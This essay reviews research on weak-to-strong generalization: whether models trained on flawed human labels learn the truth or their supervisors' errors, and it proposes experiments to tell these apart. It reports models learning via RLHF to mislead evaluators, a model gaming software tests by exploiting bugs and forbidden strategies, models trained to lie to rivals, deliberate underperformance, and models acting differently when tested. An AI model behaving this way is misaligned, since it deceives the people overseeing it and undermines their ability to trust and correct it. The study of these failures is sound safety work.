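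The models became more convincing without becoming noticeably more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the change in correctness for the first row as −1.8 points. Reduced evaluator effort doesn't explain the result, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and tested them slightly more. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct outputs instead, correctness rose and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the harm, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

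The programming result looks most like a model learning its supervisor's predictable error. The model trained only on a reward that resembled human evaluators' habits and never saw the tests they wrote, yet its wrong programs could pass every one of an evaluator's tests.

The question-answering results are weaker evidence than they first appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passages. The student therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't identify it, so the main thing left to learn was persuasion.

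Chandna and colleagues repeated the first of the three experiments with a newer model and gave both the student and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the other two experiments. In the programming experiment, the software had cut short about a third of the problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this and similar faults explained most of the effect.

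Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that developers with limited computing power often shorten inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulates people who lack the time to check long documents. The second argument is partly convincing, because people supervising superhuman work couldn't check it either. But a superhuman student would know things its supervisor didn't, whereas Wen and colleagues' student usually lacked the answer too.

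| What the student could read | What the reward model could read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A short excerpt | Nothing | Original experiment: more convincing, no more accurate |
| The full passage | The full passage | Repeat: accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |
| The full passage | Nothing | Neither team tested this |

The case closest to superhuman supervision is untested. An informed student might still learn mainly to persuade, because the reward model could not distinguish true claims from false ones when both are well argued. Alternatively, true claims might be easier for the student to argue convincingly.

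*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the general concern. It measured four kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of answers the highest rating, but all four kinds had become more common in a test about selling products. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. They doubt only that Wen and colleagues measured how much it happens when developers use paid annotators, who have less reason than a user to favour a pleasing answer.

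### Models that do better than their raters

The repeated experiment also supports the strategy's defenders. The reward model had learned from the preferences of people comparing chatbot answers and had not been trained to check claims about these stories, yet training against it raised the student's accuracy by 23 points. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, with three minutes each, judged only about 59% of the original model's answers correctly. The comparison is loose, because those evaluators didn't supply the ratings and had less time to read than the models did, but it shows that training a model to win approval can sometimes make its answers more accurate.

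Models can also apply people's criteria more consistently than individual people do. For *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), two people coded 200 turns of conversation on features such as whether the turn contained a challenge. On that feature, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the human answer key much more closely than the two coders agreed with each other, although it had not trained on their labels. This is what one would expect if the model had learned the criterion and did not repeat each coder's occasional slips. Because the answer key comes from the coders, it cannot show whether the model would be right where both of them are wrong.

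Another way to avoid raters' mistakes is to train only on problems easy enough for people to label reliably. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that pretrained models often do well on hard questions after training on easy ones, sometimes as well as models trained on hard questions. The result held for several training methods and seven measures of difficulty, such as a question's grade level. Because hard questions cost more to label and are labelled wrongly more often, training on easy ones can be better even for a developer who mainly wants good performance on hard ones.

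Later tests are less favourable. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divided six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty for language models, and found that performance fell significantly as the gap between training and test difficulty grew. This happened whether the training material was easier or harder than the test material, and for models of various families and sizes. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied student models that learn from a teacher model's feedback on their own attempts at mathematics problems. Students trained only on grade-school problems, or only on extremely hard ones, generally did worse than those trained on a mixture.

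The results may differ partly because some measures of difficulty reflect what is hard for people and others reflect what is hard for models. Six of Hase and colleagues' seven measures are of the first kind, and a question for older pupils may be no harder for a language model than one for younger pupils. The earlier result is the better guide if superhuman tasks are hard for people but easy for the model, and the later results are better if the tasks are hard for both.

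Success on hard questions also doesn't show which rule the student learned. If the code reviewer labelled only changes with faults she recognises, her labels would be correct but would fit "safe" and "what she would call safe" equally well. Hase and colleagues' experiments leave the same ambiguity, because people knew the answers to the hard questions.

### Exploiting the score

Some capable models earn high scores without doing the task as intended. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating on software tasks by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's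 documentation also acknowledges cases of cheating.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR considers none of its estimates of the model's time horizon robust. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

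This is probably a different failure from supervisor imitation. A student that imitates the code reviewer approves race conditions because she does, and she would defend its verdict if asked. A person who set one of METR's tasks would reject a forbidden strategy on seeing it, because the score mismeasured what the person wanted and the person's own judgement was correct. Closer inspection can correct this kind of error, but showing the reviewer more of the student's approvals would not reveal her blind spot.

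Wen and colleagues' programs fall somewhere between the two. The evaluators sincerely approved them, but did so because they had run too few tests. With more time, they would have rejected many of them. As tasks become harder to check, it may matter less in practice whether a supervisor would object with more time, because no one objects in either case.

METR's findings also bear on the hope that a capable model will learn what its supervisors meant. GPT-5.6 Sol used some strategies that the task had ruled out, so stating an intention was not enough to make the model follow it. METR adds that the wording of instructions and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Its post doesn't establish which part of training produced the behaviour, and scores from automatic tests could have encouraged it even if no human rater made a mistake.

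### Limits of observation

Outsiders can rarely tell what a commercial model learned from human judgements and what it learned from other sources. The preference model for Claude 2 combined human judgements of helpfulness with an AI system's judgements of harmlessness. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. Yang and colleagues could separate the stages of training only because they used small open models, though the pretraining data for one of the three was unavailable. Their results may not hold for the largest assistants, whose developers use other data and far more reinforcement learning.

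Reinforcement learning also differs from most weak-to-strong experiments in that the model writes the items the supervisor judges. It can learn to leave race conditions in its code only if some of its drafts contain them and the reward fails to penalise them. None of these studies of sycophancy or misled evaluators yields a PGR, because none compares a student with both its own raters and a strong ceiling on the same questions.

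The errors in these studies are also ones that somebody could detect. Sycophancy is easy to measure because researchers write a belief they know is false into the user's prompt. They have no such check for a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Signs of misconduct have a similar limitation. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, but warned that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to evade detection.

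On some questions, people can't agree on a standard. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional team independently classified 90 items about possible research questions in astronomy, using only abstracts. Their agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two leading AI models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other, giving the same label to 67 of the 90 items. Without a reliable answer key, the models' agreement could reflect something the people missed or a shared mistake.

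## Tests that could tell the two cases apart

If capable models learn the truth more easily than their supervisor's opinion, weak-to-strong generalization should work better as the capability gap between student and supervisor grows. If they learn the opinion more easily, it should work worse as the gap grows.

| Measure | If the truth is easier to learn | If the supervisor's opinion is easier to learn |
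|---|---|---|
| PGR | Stays level or rises | Falls towards 0 |
| Error replication rate | Falls | Rises towards 1 |
| Answers where truth and human opinion conflict | Match the truth more often | Match human opinion more often |

The research group EleutherAI explains the pessimistic prediction by saying that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not being too good at predicting the weak labels.

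These predictions differ only for errors that the student can foresee. Both sides expect a student to average out random errors, so a test with only random errors can't tell the two cases apart. Larger students have so far copied fewer errors from small supervising models, but that trend could reverse. As models grow, they might first get better at recognising race conditions and only later at predicting when reviewers will miss them.

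### Why PGR is not enough

Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and the ceiling model makes no errors. Two students are each wrong on 10%, so both have a PGR of 0.5. The first repeats half of the supervisor's errors and adds none, so its error replication rate is 50%. The second repeats a tenth of them (2% of all questions) and makes new errors on another 8%, so its rate is 10%.

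The second student is wrong on 10% of the questions the supervisor got right and on 10% of those she got wrong, so its errors are unrelated to hers. The first student is wrong only where she is, so if she checked its answers, she would approve all of its mistakes and object only where it had corrected hers.

PGR can also fall when the student isn't copying the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time. One student reaches 72% against a ceiling of 80%, and a larger one reaches 75% against a ceiling of 90%. The PGR falls from 0.6 to 0.5, although the larger student is more accurate.

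The error replication rate needs a comparison too, because student and supervisor may both fail on a hard question without the student copying the supervisor. Researchers can have two equally accurate groups of reviewers label the same code changes, train one student on each group's labels, and then look at the changes that only one group got wrong. If each student repeats 40% of its own group's errors but only 15% of the other group's, the difference of 25 percentage points comes from the labels.

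These measurements can require many correct labels. With 100 supervisor errors, researchers can estimate a replication rate near 50% to within about 10 points. Finding 100 errors takes about 500 correctly labelled questions if the supervisor is wrong on 20% of them, but about 3,300 if she is wrong on 3%.

### Human labels that experts can check

The most direct test uses people as the weak supervisors, on questions that they find hard but experts can settle. Cotra proposed a similar test in 2021, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without expert help. Experts then compare the result with the model's work under their own supervision.

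*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) tested this on two difficult question-answering tasks. Non-experts questioned a model in conversation before choosing their answers, a simple strategy that worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well". According to *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024), the participants did better with the model's help than either they or the model did alone.

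*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software. A user asks a model to write the requirements for a program that the user lacks the expertise to specify or check. An expert who took no part in the writing then evaluates the result.

These experiments measure how well people can direct a model or answer questions with its help. A test of weak-to-strong generalization also has to train a student model on the people's unaided labels and check whether it outperforms those people. The image experiments by Wei and colleagues come closer because they trained networks on crowd workers' labels, but recognising objects such as trucks takes no expertise.

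For code, researchers could collect old changes whose bugs were found later and ask junior reviewers to label them. They would train students of several sizes on those labels and have specialists label a separate test set. The specialists should run the programs as well as read them, in case they overlook the same bugs as the juniors. The researchers would also train a ceiling model on correct labels and another student on labels with as many errors as the juniors made, but placed at random.

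The experiment also needs evidence that the student could have imitated the reviewers' errors. Researchers can train a second copy of the strong model to predict the reviewers' answers, continuing until its predictions stop improving. If this copy predicts 70% of the errors and the student repeats only 15%, training favoured the truth even though imitation was possible. If the copy predicts only 17%, the same 15% is little evidence either way, because the student could have learned to imitate few of the errors.

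Evidence that larger students repeat more of their own reviewers' errors would weaken the defenders' case. The critics' case would be weaker if the largest students repeated few of these errors even as models of the same size became better at predicting the reviewers.

### Planted errors

Researchers can control how predictable the errors are by adding them to correct labels. The 2023 tests with synthetic errors compared a few kinds of mistake. A graded test would instead vary how closely the errors follow one pattern while keeping the total number of errors the same.

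Suppose 10% of code changes contain a race condition and 10% of all labels are wrong. The researchers vary how many of the wrong labels fall on race conditions.

| Share of wrong labels that fall on race conditions | Labels wrong on race conditions | Labels wrong on other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 40% | 6.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 4.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

A flexible student with unlimited labels and no preference for the truth starts approving race conditions once more than half of the labels on them are wrong. A student that still rejects them when 80% of those labels are wrong must have some preference for the truth, and the percentage at which it starts approving them measures how strong that preference is. With a fixed number of labels, the defenders' argument implies that larger students should switch at a higher percentage, and the critics' argument implies a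 lower one.

Researchers should also plant an arbitrary error for comparison, such as approving every faulty change to files whose names have an even number of letters. A model should need as many examples to learn to recognise the arbitrary error as it needs for race conditions. If students learn the human-like mistake from fewer labels, pretraining has probably made human opinion easier to imitate. If they learn both equally fast, there is much less reason to worry that it has.

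The planted mistakes can come from real human data. Mallen and colleagues had their character Bob, among other rules, treat a sentence as contradicting another if it contained a word such as "no" or "never". This rule came from a pattern that earlier researchers had found in human-written examples.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) planted an error in the reward instead of the labels. A small Qwen model was given a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to classify the answer as right or wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the imagined evaluator was. The rate of false agreement was 47.4% before training and 47.9% after ordinary training.

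If suggestibility was spread evenly over that range, accepting a wrong answer earned the same average reward as rejecting it, so the reward favored neither truth nor agreement. The model kept agreeing about as often as before. The sums were so easy that ignorance is unlikely to explain this.

Harris and colleagues then told the model during training how suggestible each evaluator was. At test time, they described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a kind the model had never seen in training. False agreement fell to 21.6%, although three of the nine training runs barely improved. When they broke the match between descriptions and rewards by shuffling the descriptions during training, the rate stayed at 47.6%. The accurate descriptions therefore helped the model separate the right answer from what the evaluator would reward.

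A second experiment trained a model on articles with a political slant. Its rate of even-handed answers fell from 82.0% to 49.8%, so the model adopted much of the slant. Describing the slant during training, and asking for no bias afterwards, raised the rate to 64.8%, recovering just under half of the loss. Another AI model graded the answers, and Harris and colleagues regard both experiments as proofs of concept. The method also needs someone to describe the supervisor's weakness, so it can't be used on a blind spot that nobody knows about.

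### Labels collected before the answer is known

When experts already know the answers, those answers may be in the student's pretraining data. Researchers can avoid this by collecting labels on open questions, training the student on them, and then waiting until the answers are known.

In forecasting, for example, people could estimate the chance that each of several thousand new drugs will win approval. Suppose their estimates average 70%, but only 55% of the drugs are approved. A student model trained on those estimates has copied their optimism if its own average is 69%, and has corrected most of it if its average is 57%. Researchers have to judge this over many drugs, because a drug with a 70% chance of approval still has a 30% chance of not being approved.

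The student's pretraining must end before any of the outcomes are known. A second copy of the model would train on the outcomes of earlier drugs to provide an approximate ceiling. A third would make forecasts without training on people's estimates, to show whether the model was already optimistic.

Answers in mathematics are less noisy. Mathematicians could judge whether each statement on a list is true, and a computer could later check formal proofs or disproofs. Someone would still have to confirm that each formal statement means the same as the original. The statements that people settle may be easier than the rest, so the researchers should fix the list in advance and report how many statements remain open.

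Nobody can tune the training method to answers that don't exist yet, whereas the AI agents that reached a PGR of 0.97 used an existing answer key at every step. The results would weaken the defenders' case if the students shared a bias of their human supervisors that the ceiling model lacked, and the critics' case if large students corrected a bias that the supervisors shared and that a model trained to predict them could foresee.

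### Internal measurements

Researchers can also test whether a student represents the truth and the rater's opinion separately, and which of the two controls its answers. Truth probes are the obvious tool, but a probe can appear to measure one when it measures the other.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how this can happen. Jayabahu gave language models a secret number, 0 or 1, in the prompt and used rewards to train them to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. One model, Gemma-2-9B, learned to lie to the rival in every test. A probe trained on the ally conversations to detect the true number had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival conversations, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

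A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, with the true number as the label, reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still encoded the true number when the model lied. Training only on conversations with an ally can't determine whether a probe detects the true number or the required answer, because the two are always the same there. If it detects the required answer, it ranks the true numbers backwards in conversations with a rival, where the two are always opposite.

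To train a probe that distinguishes whether code is safe from whether the code reviewer thinks it is safe, researchers would likewise have to include correctly labelled examples of race conditions, so somebody must already know that she misses them.

The choice of layer also matters. In the models Jayabahu examined most closely, the ally-only probe also reached 1.000 in earlier layers and ranked the numbers backwards only in later ones. Mallen and colleagues likewise found that probes trained on truthful answers generalized best from the middle layers.

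Training a new probe for each condition can create false differences. Jayabahu gave another model 14 instructions. Under one of them, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on the rival conversations, while a probe trained under a reference instruction and reused unchanged scored 0.986. A fixed probe can therefore help compare one student before and after weak training. Students of different sizes need separate probes, however, so a trend across sizes is harder to interpret.

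Jayabahu's mixed probe had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only probe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt also stated the number, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it. When the models had to infer the number, none reliably deceived rivals.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives some evidence that models represent truth and opinion separately. A probe for what people of a past era believed was nearly at right angles to the truth probe. But according to the paper, truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

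Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning a student on weak labels can make the truth easier to read from it. A linear probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers, so a student's answers can understate what it represents.

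Researchers could find out which representation controls the answers by altering a student's activations along each direction and seeing which change reverses its verdict on race conditions. Finding that students clearly represent the truth but answer according to the reviewer's opinion would count against the defenders, while finding that they clearly represent her opinion and still answer correctly would count against the critics.

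### What no test can remove

Each of these designs eventually needs correct answers, but the strategy is meant for tasks where none are available. Without correct labels, any procedure for judging whether the student beats its supervisor is wrong at least half the time in at least one of Li and Cai's two worlds.

If experts check 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find no dangerous error, the rate of such errors is probably below 0.1%. That figure doesn't apply to questions the experts can't check, where the supervisor's errors may also be different. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which confidently wrong labels made a student's learning unstable when the data changed.

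*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) distinguishes hard tasks that people cannot label from those they can label only unreliably. A student trained without labels for the hard tasks has had no chance to copy wrong ones, so its success is weak evidence that a student would succeed when given unreliable labels.

*Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* (Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) suggests shortening the extrapolation by supervising and testing models in fields that are about as hard as alignment research but easier for people to evaluate. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be one such field, perhaps only because people have worked on it for longer. Developers could run these tests on the same models they plan to deploy, and hope that good behaviour carries over to a field of similar difficulty. The paper accepts that this is far from guaranteed to work,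 and that transfer to a very different subject, such as population ethics, would be harder.

A student that behaves differently when tested is a separate problem, because it could answer correctly in all four designs and incorrectly afterwards. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expect that models could probably tell easily checked fields from the ones developers care about. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2023 OpenAI experiments, raises the same worry in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). He describes applying the method to tasks nobody can evaluate as a "leap of faith on generalization". He expects superhuman models to know when developers are taking this leap, which would make it a natural moment for a model to turn against them.

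Random checks help if they are possible. Suppose a student deliberately answers 3% of questions wrongly. If experts spend weeks checking each of 100 answers, chosen at random after the student has given them, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong answer. But they would not catch a student that held back only on questions beyond any expert.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore recommend a different test for models that may be scheming. One team trains copies of the model to undermine a training method, and another team must show that the method still works on them. This test may be too strict for methods that read a model's activations, because the first team can shape those activations in ways that a scheming model probably couldn't. A commenter on the post thinks that no weak-to-strong method could pass, though some forms of assisted oversight could. Radhakrishnan and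 colleagues don't see how to gain much confidence that weak-to-strong methods would work on scheming models, but they don't consider this fatal.

### Weak labels with assisted oversight

Leike expects developers to combine weak-to-strong training with scalable oversight. For example, people could use an AI assistant to help them compare answers, and a strong model could learn from their choices. People could also judge debates between AI systems, and a strong model could extend their judgements to new debates. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose letting raters ask the model to criticise its own answers, then training only on the comparisons the raters are confident about.

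Combining weak-to-strong training with other methods reduces how much each has to achieve. Leike guesses that plain weak-to-strong training might cover one of the four orders of magnitude of effective compute between human level and the moderately superhuman model in OpenAI's plan. The fact that judging work is easier than producing it might cover another one or two, and assisted oversight or other techniques would have to cover the rest. He stresses that these figures are rough. If they are right, tests of weak-to-strong training should focus on fairly small gaps and use labels from people who had assistance.

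The errors that remain after assistance matter more than the number it removes. Suppose people are wrong on 20% of questions without help, half of them through random slips and half through predictable mistakes. An assistant catches 90% of the slips but only 40% of the predictable mistakes, which leaves errors on 7% of questions. A student that averages out the slips but copies the predictable mistakes would be wrong on 10% of questions if the people had no assistance and 6% if they did. If the ceiling model makes no errors, the student's PGR falls from 0.5 to 0.14 even though assistance has made it more accurate. Tests of combined methods should therefore compare the final students' errors rather than their PGR.

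Assistance can also introduce new errors. If the assistant is a copy of the student, the student may easily predict where it will mislead people, so researchers should repeat the test with a different assistant. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studied debate and "consultancy", in which a single AI system tries to convince a judge who asks it questions. The judges were weaker language models rather than humans, so the results can't show which human errors remain after assistance.

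Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that if models aren't scheming, researchers can use sandwiching to compare all these methods directly. They would set aside the correct answers in some field and see how well each method does without them. A full comparison would include unaided labels, assisted labels and a student trained on each.

Leike dislikes the leap of faith but thinks weak-to-strong training could still be useful for checking a model trained by another method. For this use, it matters more that the student makes different mistakes from the other method than that it is highly accurate. If the other method misses 5% of faulty answers and the student independently misses 40%, only 2% get past both.

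In many of the combinations Leike describes, the strong student serves as the reward model for training another system. A test of these combinations has to include that training, which the 2023 experiments left out, and experts have to check the trained system's answers.
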